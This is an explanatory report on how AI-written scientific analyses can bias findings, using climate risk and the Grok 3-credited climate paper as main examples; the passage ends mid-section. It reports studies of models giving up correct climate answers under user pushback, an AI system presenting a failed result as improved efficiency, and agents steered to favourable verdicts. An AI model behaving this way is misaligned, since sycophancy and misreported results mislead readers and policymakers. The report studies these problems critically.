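# Biased AI-Written Scientific Analyses: How Climate Risk and Other Findings Get Distorted, and How to Detect It

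## What counts as a distorted AI-written analysis

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including working code, in response to instructions. Developers have connected these models to search engines and to computers where they can run their own code, which lets them take a study from a question to a written conclusion with little human help. An *AI analyst* is a language model that receives data and a question, writes and runs its own code, and reports a conclusion. A *deep research system* is a product that searches the web or the scientific literature over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Some of this work now circulates under a model's name, such as a 2025 climate paper credited to the chatbot Grok 3.

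An AI-written analysis can contain plain errors, such as a false number or a citation to a paper that does not exist. Bias is harder to catch when every sentence is accurate but the conclusion is still skewed. For example, a summary of sea-level research might quote a real figure from the bottom of a published range, stop at 2050 and describe the outlook as uncertain. A reader who verified it line by line would find nothing to correct. Climate risk is a good main example because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has documented the state of the evidence with unusual care, so readers can check an analysis for bias by comparing it with the IPCC's assessments.

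### How common such work is

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2026) gives the most useful figures on how many researchers use these tools. It surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent (a tool such as Claude Code or Codex that writes and runs analysis code on its own) more than once a week. The share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. The sample probably tilts towards enthusiasts, since the invitation offered access to Anthropic's own product. But the figures may understate current use, because the question covered only command-line tools and the answers are now nine months old. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate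 that yearly spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025. Software engineers adopted these tools first, so that figure is little direct evidence about researchers, but their use has probably grown too.

Policy researchers report wide use of AI under a looser definition. APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), from an American association of public policy scholars, drew 322 responses in April and May. More than 80% of respondents used general-purpose AI assistants, and nearly two-thirds did so at least weekly. Neither survey was designed to measure AI use among climate scientists or the consultancies that write flood-risk reports.

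Cost is barely an obstacle to producing fully automated papers. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that one system, The AI Scientist, produced complete papers for roughly $15 each, and that another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of four papers by a system named Carl, written with varying amounts of human input, without knowing what Carl was.

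### From question to prose

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a deep research task as a series of steps. At each step, the system picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise), adds the output to a store of evidence and notes, and uses that store to pick its next action. After the last step, it writes the report from that store. An AI analyst works in much the same way, but with a dataset instead of a library. Early choices limit later ones. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a mistake at the planning stage shapes what the system goes on to search for, run and write.

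Research questions are rarely as definite as they look. Gunsilius and colleagues describe a researcher who asks a coding agent about the effect of the minimum wage on employment. The researcher might specify a statistical method or say little more than "find me something interesting". If the researcher doesn't specify whether to measure employment among teenagers or adults, the agent has to decide. A question about flood risk likewise leaves open the emissions scenario, the year and the stretch of coast.

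The system next selects its sources or data. Search tools rank documents largely by similarity of topic, so a query about whether treatment X reduces symptom Y returns papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect or refute it (the example is from Rasheed and colleagues). The system still has to choose which papers to open and how much weight to give each one. With a dataset, it has to choose which years, places and records to keep.

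An estimate depends on its *specification*, the complete set of analytic choices behind it: outcome, sample, controls, model and test. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave two coding agents the same survey data and asked each, in twenty separate runs, to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, between 14 and 107 per run. Its main specifications used two measures in the same model: the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving. Codex, OpenAI's agent, used them in separate models. Each agent gave a respectable technical reason for its choice in its plans. None of the 342 models from a comparison sample of twenty human teams used both measures together as the main variables.

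A *verdict rule* turns a set of estimates into "supported" or "not supported". Under one of Claude Code's rules, the verdict was "supported" if at least four of six estimates were negative and statistically significant. A looser rule might need a significant result on only one of two measures, which gives an analysis more ways to reach "supported". Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans set out a rule beforehand and none of Codex's did. Human researchers also vary in how they turn estimates into conclusions. Alizadeh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 73 teams analysed the same data, and the share of supportive test results accounted for only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

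The system writes the prose last, choosing which result goes into the summary and which caveat goes near the end. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which The AI Scientist was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while keeping its accuracy. In its measurements, accuracy and computation both increased. The manuscript presented this as improved training efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence.

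### P-values, confidence intervals and researcher degrees of freedom

In an invented harbour with a long tide record, the highest tide of the year exceeded a certain level in exactly half of the years of the last century. In the latest 20 years, it exceeded that level 15 times. If nothing had changed, each year would be a coin toss, and a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. That 0.04 is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this far from what a hypothesis predicts, if the hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. By convention, researchers call a result with a p-value of 0.05 or less "statistically significant".

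A 95% *confidence interval* is the range of underlying values reasonably compatible with the data. For the harbour's yearly chance of topping the old level, the interval runs from 51% to 91%. The "95%" describes the method's long-run performance, meaning that 95% of the intervals it produces in valid uses contain the true value.

The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found across 55 studies that people often misread p-values and confidence intervals, even when they have advanced statistical training. A p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) notes that the calculation also assumes nobody chose which analysis to present by looking at the results, an assumption that matters a good deal for automated work.

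Suppose the analyst treats one storm year differently and the tally drops to 14 of 20. The p-value rises to 0.12, so a report can truthfully state that it found no statistically significant change. But the interval now runs from 46% to 88%, so the data are still compatible with the sea passing the old level in almost nine years out of ten. Concluding "no effect" from "not significant" may be the easiest way to understate a risk while reporting every number correctly, and Greenland and colleagues list it among the standard misinterpretations.

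The decision about the storm year is a small example of what Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) call *researcher degrees of freedom* in *False-Positive Psychology*. These are the many decisions a study leaves open, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which outcomes to compare and which controls to add. They simulated experiments with no real effect, where a single analysis fixed in advance would produce a significant result 5% of the time. Freedom over four common decisions raised the rate to 61%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 students and reported, using legitimate statistics, that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles had made the students nearly a year and a half younger. They attribute such findings to ambiguity about the right choice combined with a wish for a significant result, not necessarily to bad faith.

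An analyst can also use the same freedom to hide a real effect. If any one test would detect the effect 80% of the time, an analyst with three independent tests to choose from has a 49% chance of finding at least one non-significant result.

### Error, noise, slant and steering

An isolated error is a mistake in one place, such as a mislabelled column or a wrong unit. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that agents remove almost all the failures in which a script crashes or returns incomplete results, but only about half of those in which it runs and returns a wrong value. The remaining mistakes are therefore mostly ones that produce no visible failure. Someone who finds such a mistake can still correct it, and it gives no particular reason to expect the next one to skew the results in the same direction.

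Run-to-run noise is the scatter among repeated runs of the same system on the same task. In the immigration experiment, 2 of Claude Code's 20 neutral runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis and 18 concluded that they did not, even though the instructions and data were identical. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), estimates for a question about television news and political views ranged from below zero to above it, although that spread also reflects differences between models and instructions. A reader needs reports from repeated runs to detect this noise and average it out.

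*Slant* is a systematic lean of conclusions, emphasis or omissions in one direction, which averaging does not remove. A recent example comes from human researchers. The University of Cologne described work by Minderhoud and Seeger, who compared 385 recent publications on coastal hazards with measured sea levels. More than 90% of the studies had used no sea-level measurements and relied instead on a "geoid", a model that estimates the sea surface from the Earth's gravity and rotation. Measured coastal sea level is higher than two common geoids by 0.27 m and 0.24 m on average, according to passages from their paper quoted in Spatial Source's *Global sea-level rise inaccurately assessed*. The gap varies widely from coast to coast, and in some places measured sea level is probably below the geoid, but the differences don't cancel out. With a further metre of sea-level rise, the correction puts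 31–37% more land below sea level. Nobody intended to play down flooding, but the studies shared a convenient default, and a deep research system that summarised them accurately would repeat their slant.

AI analysts can also slant results without intending to. In the minimum-wage case, an agent might look at the data and then choose to study teenagers because the effect is larger for them. It would then be using the same data to choose the question and to answer it. Gunsilius and colleagues stress that this distorts the p-value even if the agent describes its chosen analysis accurately and never deliberately searches for a favourable result.

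In deliberate steering, someone who wants a particular answer writes the instructions to produce it. This works worryingly well. Bertran and colleagues shifted the conclusions on all three of their datasets by changing only the AI analyst's instructions or the underlying model. A steered report can be identical to one slanted unintentionally, and readers seldom see the instructions that would distinguish them.

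### The forms that understatement takes

Most of the ways an analysis can understate climate risk fall into seven forms, each with an opposite that overstates it. The evidence in the first six rows below comes from *Summary for Policymakers*, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, the IPCC's 2021 digest of the physical science. The IPCC uses words such as "likely" for defined degrees of certainty. The lines in the last two columns and the tide gauges in the final row are invented.

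| Form | Evidence | Understated | Overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low magnitude | Likely sea-level rise of 0.44–0.76 m by 2100 under intermediate emissions | "Expect 0.44 m by 2100." | "Expect 0.76 m by 2100." |
| Weakened confidence term | Antarctic ice loss this century is likely | "Antarctica might lose some ice." | "Antarctica is certain to lose ice." |
| Missing worst case | Under very high emissions, a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 cannot be ruled out (low confidence) | "At most, seas will rise 1.01 m." | "Plan on 2 m by 2100." |
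| Short time horizon | With 2°C of warming, a rise of 2–6 m over 2,000 years (low confidence) | A table of sea levels that ends in 2050 | "Seas will rise 6 m", with no date |
| Doubt about human causes | Human influence on warming is unequivocal; confidence in long-term trends in the total number of tropical cyclones is low | "Scientists are still studying what drives warming." | "Emissions have made cyclones more frequent." |
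| False balance | Humans caused about 1.07°C of warming; natural drivers contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C | "Human and natural factors both affect temperature." | Equal space for the assessed range and one alarming outlier |
| Verdict softer than the estimates | Five of six tide gauges show a faster rise | "Evidence of acceleration is inconclusive." | "Acceleration is beyond dispute." |

Several of the understated lines are true. Scientists still study what drives warming, and natural factors affect temperature. Some of the omissions may also be reasonable, since a report on a jetty with a 25-year working life can fairly stop at 2050. One such choice is weak evidence of distortion, but six in the same report, all favoring the same side, are harder to explain by the client's needs.

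The distortion in the last row is easy to miss if you check only the numbers. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its "supported" verdicts went from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, while its estimates barely moved. Those verdicts were stronger than the estimates warranted, but the same mechanism could also produce verdicts that are too weak.

The worst-case row is harder to judge than the others because the evidence has changed. The figure of nearly 2 m is for a very high emissions scenario called SSP5-8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who design the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, now judge emissions that high to be implausible, given cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. A report that still presents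 SSP5-8.5 as the expected path therefore overstates the risk. But a report thatrejects all high-end outcomes for this reason understates it, because warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new, lower top scenario, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*.

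## A worked case: the 2025 climate paper credited to Grok 3

*A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Grok 3 beta, Cohler and colleagues, 2025) concludes that natural processes explain recent climate change and that human emissions hardly matter. Its first author is a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other four are people. The journal, *Science of Climate Change*, accepted the paper on 18 March 2025, twelve days after receiving it. People then shared it online as the first peer-reviewed climate study led by an AI. Jacob reports in *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial*, a fact-check for the news agency AFP, that the paper spread rapidly after a blog post by the Covid-19 contrarian Robert Malone and drew more than a million views on X.

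Two of the co-authors, the astrophysicist Willie Soon and the retired University of Delaware professor David Legates, were already well-known opponents of mainstream climate science. Jonathan Cohler works at a Massachusetts firm, Cohler & Associates, and Franklin Soon was a high-school student who edited the references. Jacob reports that Willie Soon has received more than a million dollars from the fossil fuel industry over the years. In a press release included in Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, the co-authors answer that his employer managed all of that money and that this paper had no outside funding.

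The journal dates from 2021 and has the support of the Norwegian Climate Realists, a group that rejects the IPCC's account of CO₂ and warming, according to Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?*. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* quotes the journal's stated aim, which is to publish work that contradicts the IPCC's hypotheses. The journal's editor-in-chief, the physicist Hermann Harde, is an author of 9 of the paper's 47 references. None of this makes the paper wrong, but it means the journal's peer review is weak evidence that the paper is right, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

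### How the co-authors steered the model

The paper's statement of contributions credits the model with drafting all of the text and the co-authors with "a crucial role in steering its development". They pointed out that the model had left out recent papers by Harde and Willie Soon, and it revised its assessment after what they call a dialogue about that evidence. They also corrected many faulty citations, but some remain. The conclusion cites an ice-core study for a result about the Sun, and the paper cites a 2005 correction to an article on soot for how much computer code today's climate models share.

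The revision matters most. The model's first assessment was different enough to need changing, but the co-authors published neither that version nor their prompts, so nobody else can measure how far the conclusion moved. In a Hungarian physics mailing list exchange preserved in Varga's *A mesterseges intelligencia (MI) mar publikal* (2025), Gábor Drótos called guidance on references "exactly" manipulation, because a model's output depends so heavily on the text it receives. That is a little too strong, since a human supervisor also tells a student which papers are missing, and nobody calls it manipulation. The problem here is that the papers the co-authors chose to name came from one of them and the journal's editor.

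### The 4% argument

The paper judged the very high emissions scenario SSP5-8.5 highly unlikely, and the designers of the new climate scenarios now agree. Its central argument about carbon, however, fails on the paper's own figures.

The authors start from the roughly 230 GtC (billion tonnes of carbon) that enters the atmosphere each year, of which 80 comes from oceans, 140 from plants and soils, and 10 from people. They consider the human share, about 4%, negligible. The percentage is roughly right, but it leaves out the carbon that oceans and land remove. The amount in the air rises only if more goes in than comes out.

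The authors also write that natural sinks "rapidly neutralize" human emissions, with the ocean absorbing about 5 GtC a year and the land about 3. Together that is 8 GtC, less than the 10 that people emit. The table compares their numbers with the measured ones for 2025 in *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the annual accounts of the Global Carbon Project, an international research network.

| GtC per year | Grok 3 beta and colleagues | *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (for 2025) |
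|---|---|---|
| Human emissions | 10 | 11.7 ± 0.9 |
| Net ocean uptake | about 5 | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
| Net land uptake | about 3 | 3.6 ± 0.9 |
| Left in the air | about 2 (by subtraction) | 4.4 ± 0.2 (measured) |

The last column doesn't quite add up, because the sink estimates are imperfect and leave 0.5 GtC unexplained. But the argument against the paper doesn't need the sink estimates, or the 230 GtC either. Carbon is conserved, so:

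change in the air = human emissions + natural inflow − natural outflow

For 2025 that gives 4.4 = 11.7 + (natural inflow − natural outflow), so nature removed 7.3 GtC more than it released. The uncertainty is about 0.9 GtC, so measurement error can't plausibly make nature a net source. For that, human emissions would have had to be below 4.4 GtC, which is less than half of fossil emissions alone.

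The same calculation works for the whole industrial era. The authors put cumulative human emissions at 2,000 GtC, which is much too high, and the gain in the air at 298 GtC. *2025 Global Carbon Budget* (2025), a blog summary of the previous year's accounts, gives 752 GtC emitted and 312 GtC gained. The authors may have confused tonnes of carbon with tonnes of CO₂, which weighs about 3.7 times as much as the carbon in it. The mistake favours their case because it lowers the share of emissions that stayed in the air from 41.5% to 15%. Even with their figure, people emitted far more than the air gained, so nature absorbed the difference.

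They also point to the 2020 lockdowns, when emissions fell by about 0.7 GtC with no visible effect on the CO₂ record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They infer that natural sinks adjusted within months, which makes the common mistake of treating an undetected effect as no effect. A drop of 0.7 GtC is only about 0.3 parts per million (ppm) of CO₂. By their account, the record rose by 2.0 ppm that year, so without lockdowns it might have risen by 2.3. Natural variation easily hides a difference of that size. Between 2024 and 2025, the yearly increase in atmospheric carbon fell by 3.6 GtC, about five times the lockdown drop in emissions.

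Warming does weaken carbon sinks, so there is some truth in a related argument, that temperature changes come 6–12 months before changes in CO₂ and must therefore cause them. *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget* estimates that this effect has added 8.3 ± 1.4 ppm of CO₂ since 1960, out of a total rise of more than 100 ppm.

### Residence time and adjustment time

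The paper's second carbon argument is that CO₂ stays in the air for only about four years, so human emissions can't build up. The figure comes from dividing the carbon in the atmosphere by the amount that flows through it each year. With current numbers, that is about 900 GtC divided by 230 GtC per year, or 3.9 years. The arithmetic is correct, and the result is the *residence time*, the average time a molecule spends in the air before the ocean or a plant takes it up.

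The *adjustment time* is a different quantity that measures how long a *rise* in CO₂ lasts. If someone adds 10 red coins to a jar of 900 white ones, then each year swaps 230 coins at random with a much larger jar, most of the red coins will be gone after a few years. The first jar will still hold 910 coins, because every coin removed was replaced. Residence time corresponds to how long a red coin stays in the jar, but the climate responds to the total amount of CO₂ in the atmosphere.

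The net flow gives a rough estimate of the adjustment time. The air now holds about 315 GtC more than in 1750, and nature removes about 7 GtC a year on balance. If removal stayed proportional to the excess, most of the excess would take more than 40 years to remove, which is ten times the residence time. The real decline would be slower, because carbon moves into the deep ocean only gradually. In the standard model that the authors criticise, about a quarter of emissions remains in the air after 500 years.

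The two arguments also depend on each other. If human carbon left the atmosphere on a four-year timescale, today's emissions could sustain an excess of only about 46 GtC. The other 270 GtC or so would have to come from nature, which the mass balance rules out.

Harde made the residence-time argument in a 2017 paper in *Global and Planetary Change*. Gavin Schmidt's *Harde Times* (2018) quotes the later findings of three members of the journal's editorial board. Harde had suggested five reviewers, none of them an expert on the carbon cycle. Two accepted, and neither questioned the science. Peter Köhler and colleagues then published a rebuttal, and the journal rejected Harde's reply after outside experts called his argument "too simplistic, based on invalid assumptions". The Grok paper cites Harde's 2017 article as support but omits Köhler's rebuttal from its references. A reader who checked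 the citation would find a real paper that contains the claim.

### Unadjusted temperatures

The authors prefer raw thermometer readings to the adjusted records that climate agencies publish. But if a weather station moves from a town roof to a cooler airfield, its raw record shows a drop in temperature even if the local climate hasn't changed. Agencies compare neighbouring stations to find and remove such jumps, though calling this "adjustment" can make it sound like tampering. It's reasonable to ask whether agencies do this well, and the authors raise real difficulties, such as missing station histories.

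Their main evidence, though, is that rural stations in the contiguous United States, which covers less than 2% of the Earth's surface, have averaged a steady 12.2°C since the 1930s. The global satellite record they cite, from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, shows warming of 0.13°C per decade since 1979. It doesn't use weather stations, so station adjustments can't have created the trend. The authors use it to argue that climate models overestimate warming, which is a separate question from whether the world has warmed.

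They also cite a network of 114 well-placed American stations, which showed no statistically significant trend from 2005 to 2023. They report that its yearly values vary by about ±0.28°C. If that is a standard deviation, a 19-year trend has a 95% margin of roughly ±0.25°C per decade, so a trend as large as the satellite one could go undetected. They describe the readings as stable at 0.4°C above their own 2005–2020 average, which is impossible for most of the record because the 2005–2020 readings must average zero relative to that baseline. They report that Arctic sea ice has been stable since 2007, although the data they list begin in 1979.

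### What critics said and how the authors replied

The scientists who spoke to AFP mostly criticized how the paper was produced. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates scientific malpractice, noted that it lists datasets but no prompts. Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, criticized the paper's argument that the Sun, rather than CO₂, explains the warming. He told Jacob that this argument relies on a study by Soon that depends on a single outlying reconstruction of the Sun's output, and that a recent re-examination found that reconstruction to be "completely made up". Mark Neff, a professor of environmental sciences, objected that language models cannot reason. Neff's criticism is the weakest, since the 4% argument would be just as wrong if a person had written it.

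In a letter of 16 April 2025, which Varga reproduces, the authors defend the paper as a test of the IPCC's claims against unadjusted data. They say that their guidance ensured accuracy, and they challenge critics to name errors in the data or methods instead of attacking people. The challenge is fair, because much of the early criticism concerned the funding, the journal and the byline and did not address the carbon arithmetic.

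Their answer to Bik is less convincing. In the Camp Constitution press release, they call her request for prompts a double standard, arguing that nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thoughts. But a prompt is a written instruction from one party to another, so it belongs with the methods, like the wording of a survey question.

On 23 March, Grok's own account on X posted that it had played no part in the paper and considered it "scientifically unsound". The authors reply that this was an older version of Grok, while Black Dot Research took it to be the version credited on the paper. The version hardly matters, because a chatbot answering strangers has no record of how someone else used it. Grok's answers on climate also vary. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported that the chatbot's third version promoted fringe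 views. Both the disavowal and the paper's closing statement that it represents "Grok 3's true belief" are therefore poor evidence about the paper.

### What the AI byline added

The arguments were old. Harde's residence-time paper had appeared eight years earlier, and its rebuttal soon after. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, told AFP that AI served to make a false argument look new. It also made the argument look impartial, because Malone's readers saw the sceptics' conclusion come from a machine with no career or funding to protect. Ashwinee Panda, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to AFP that anyone can claim this neutrality and nobody can check it.

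The people involved chose the question and the journal, supplied papers the model had left out, and decided when its answer was finished. The model may well have written every sentence. It also sped up the work, since the authors say they consulted several of their databases on 24 February, 22 days before the paper was accepted.

More disclosure would have helped. *AI models and their “knowledge” of climate change* (January 2026), a post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's website, describes a similar exercise. The writer gave several models four documents that challenge the mainstream view to see whether the models' answers would shift. The post names the documents, so a reader can repeat the test with different ones, which isn't possible with the Grok dialogue.

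The byline also raises a problem of responsibility. Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which Science Feedback quotes, rule out AI authors because a program can't answer for the work or declare a conflict of interest. The human co-authors did take responsibility for this paper, but Grok 3, the lead author whose supposed independence attracted the attention, can't be held accountable for it.

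The paper reached Alaska's legislature within a week. Senate Bill 120 proposed a climate change commission to give the state a "coordinated, strategic approach", in the words of the Alaska State Legislature's *Sponsor Statement* (2025). FastDemocracy's *An Act establishing the Alaska Climate Change Emergency Response Commission* (2025) lists the paper among the opposition material for a committee hearing on 25 March. The legislature's website therefore hosts a copy, which does not imply official endorsement. The committee advanced the bill on 15 April. The last action FastDemocracy lists is the bill's referral to the finance committee three days later.

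## Where slant comes from and which way models lean on climate

The Grok 3 paper's co-authors steered their model on purpose. A model's answers can also lean without deliberate steering, because of the text it learned from, how its developer tuned it, or what the user seems to believe. On climate, these influences push in different directions. Researchers have found models that abandon established facts about warming when a user objects, and models that express more confidence in climate impacts than the IPCC does.

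### Published science favours positive results

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text, so claims that recur in that text tend to recur in its answers. Scientific papers are an uneven sample of what scientists have tried. Researchers are less likely to write up a finding of no effect (a *null result*), and journals are less likely to publish one. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments in which researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and 40 points more likely to publish them.

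Chauhan illustrates the consequences with ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. Early experiments supported it and a large literature followed, but a 2016 replication across many laboratories found little support. An AI system that retrieves mostly the early papers could propose a new self-control programme and cite real studies for every claim. An automated reviewer might then rate the proposal highly for its citations.

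To measure the distortion, Chauhan defines the *null result gap* as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. Chauhan assumes about 92% of published psychology hypotheses appear as successes. When other researchers repeated 100 psychology studies, only about 36% of the results held up, so the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan's rougher estimates are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan gives no estimate for climate science.

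The headline claim is that an AI pipeline with three stages amplifies this distortion 2.18 times. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier:

retrieval 1.4 × writing 1.3 × automated review 1.2 ≈ 2.18

Nobody measured these multipliers in a working system. The 1.4 is loosely based on the 40-point publication difference, although Chauhan concedes that a 40-point difference isn't a ratio of 1.4. The 1.3 represents evidence that language models overgeneralise when they summarise research. The 1.2 is based on studies of models acting as judges. Among other things, these studies found that GPT-4 often preferred whichever answer came first, which has no obvious connection with a preference for positive results.

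Chauhan also tries lower multipliers, which give 1.52 and 1.33, and concludes that the argument still holds. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the product could never have shown a reduction. The 2.18 is also too large to apply to the original psychology gap of 0.56, because it gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two shares. If 36% of psychology findings hold up, the gap could reach at most 0.64, or 1.14 times the original, even if the literature presented every finding as a success. Chauhan calls the result an index rather than a probability and says the multipliers still need proper calibration. The 2.18 is best treated as an illustration of how modest biases could compound.

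Measurements of single stages are more convincing. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that several models overgeneralised in 26–73% of their summaries. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11–3.26). Newer models may summarise better, but they still seem to judge research generously. In *Generics in science communication*, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated scientific conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them lower on both counts.

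Corrections don't reliably reach a model either. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok drew on 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers. AI-written papers can also become sources for later AI-written papers, which makes one line of argument look like several independent ones. The Grok 3 paper is now available from a journal and a state legislature's website, where a deep research system could find it.

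On climate, publication bias probably pushes models towards overstatement, because studies that find damage from warming are likely easier to publish than studies that find none. Other training text may add to this push. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, an analysis of about 114,000 pairs of matched claims, found that IPCC summaries and newspapers both lean towards the more severe end of the IPCC's accepted ranges. But the training text also includes work that understates the risk, such as the coastal studies that placed the sea too low, and a lot of writing by people who reject mainstream climate science. It's hard to predict how these influences will combine in a particular model.

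### Tuning, standing instructions and politics

After a model has learned from general text, but before its release, people or software that imitates them rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The developer can also write a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and users don't usually see. Both the adjustment and the system prompt can change how a model describes climate change, even when the evidence hasn't changed.

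Grok is the obvious candidate for a slant on climate, because Scientific American reported that its third version had begun to present climate change as partly a matter of perspective. Outsiders can't easily tell whether xAI changed the training text, the tuning or the system prompt, or whether the company meant to affect climate answers.

In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put questions from a German government survey of environmental attitudes to 31 models. Both Grok models scored among the lowest six, and they ranked in the lower third for how much CO₂ a person would save by following their advice. Across all 31 models, though, Kunkel and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's attitudes and its size, release date or country of origin. They suspect that tuning matters more. Several open models called Sauerkraut share a base but gave noticeably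 varied answers, which different tuning might explain.

Governments can also put pressure on developers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST, the federal standards agency, delete references to climate change and misinformation from its voluntary guidance on AI risks. This is narrower than the account in Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), which says Donald Trump declared that nobody should mitigate the risk of AI misinforming people about climate change. An executive order of the same month told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and its main target was diversity policy. Neither document asks developers to understate climate risk. A company that wants government contracts might still decide that firm statements about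 climate look partisan, but this is speculation.

Policy can more directly affect what a deep research system finds, because if an official assessment disappears, a search tool returns whatever remains. In *Disinformation Undermines Our Right to Science*, Cell (2025) accuses the Trump administration of removing access to climate information and derailing the National Climate Assessment, the US government's regular review of climate risks. Cell is a climate campaigner at the Union of Concerned Scientists, so this is one side's account, but anyone can check whether a page is still online.

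### What happens when a user disagrees

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user seems to want. It comes partly from tuning. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, credits Sharma and colleagues with linking it in 2024 to ratings that reward agreement. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, tuning a model on their ratings will make it more agreeable.

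UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London (UCL) tested this on climate, using up to 33 models and nine datasets. They presented the study, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in Antalya on 16 November 2026. The table combines results from a UN News story, Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), with details from Geographical's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026).

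| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer textbook-style climate questions | 88–96% correct for the best models |
| Decide whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | 71–77% correct for the best models |
| Decide whether two policies together achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects | 33.8% correct on average (33.3% by guessing) |
| Keep a correct answer when the user disagrees (15 models) | Accuracy fell by 31–35 percentage points |
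| Answer climate questions in 13 languages (5 models) | 88.6% correct in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu, 78.3% in Swahili |

In the disagreement test, the researchers challenged models' correct answers, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting fabricated evidence. All 15 models gave in, and some endorsed false claims, such as that CO₂ isn't the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first objection. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026) mistakenly reports this as eight in ten *models*.

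Every model gave way on some answers, but with a drop of 31–35 points, most of the correct answers must have survived even sustained pressure. Simple disagreement accounted for eight-tenths of the drop, or roughly 25–28 points, so it was enough to overturn about a quarter of the answers. This is the most worrying part of the result, because "I don't think that's right" contains no information about the climate. It can be reasonable to reconsider when an expert objects or new evidence appears, even if the evidence later proves false.

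People who commission reports often object to drafts. If a client tells a deep research system that its section on flooding seems alarmist, the system may change the finding as well as the tone, even if the client only disliked the tone. Readers of the final version won't know that an earlier one existed.

The evidence test is closer to report writing than the textbook questions are, because a deep research system constantly has to decide what a document shows. Even the best models scored 71–77%, misjudging about one case in four. Those mistakes needn't all favour one side, so they could be noise rather than slant. The errors behind the lower accuracy in Urdu or Swahili needn't favour one side either, but they matter a good deal to readers in South Asia and East Africa, where many people are especially exposed to climate change.

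The researchers checked the 656 policy questions against En-ROADS, a simulator of the world's energy and climate systems, so a "correct" answer is one that agrees with the simulator. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that the models did relatively well on the effects of individual policies but had trouble combining them. A confident claim in an AI-written report about how two measures will interact may therefore be a guess.

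Models become more sycophantic when users persist. *SPINE* (2026) tested models under pressure over many turns and counted a collapse only when a model abandoned a correct position it had already stated. The collapse rate rose with the number of turns for every model tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which had the lowest overall rates among the commercial models.

### Do models retreat into false balance?

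A model that avoids arguments could present a settled question as an open debate, which is called *false balance*. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Cheon kept the questions the same but made the user's remarks neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 answers about climate, vaccines and evolution.

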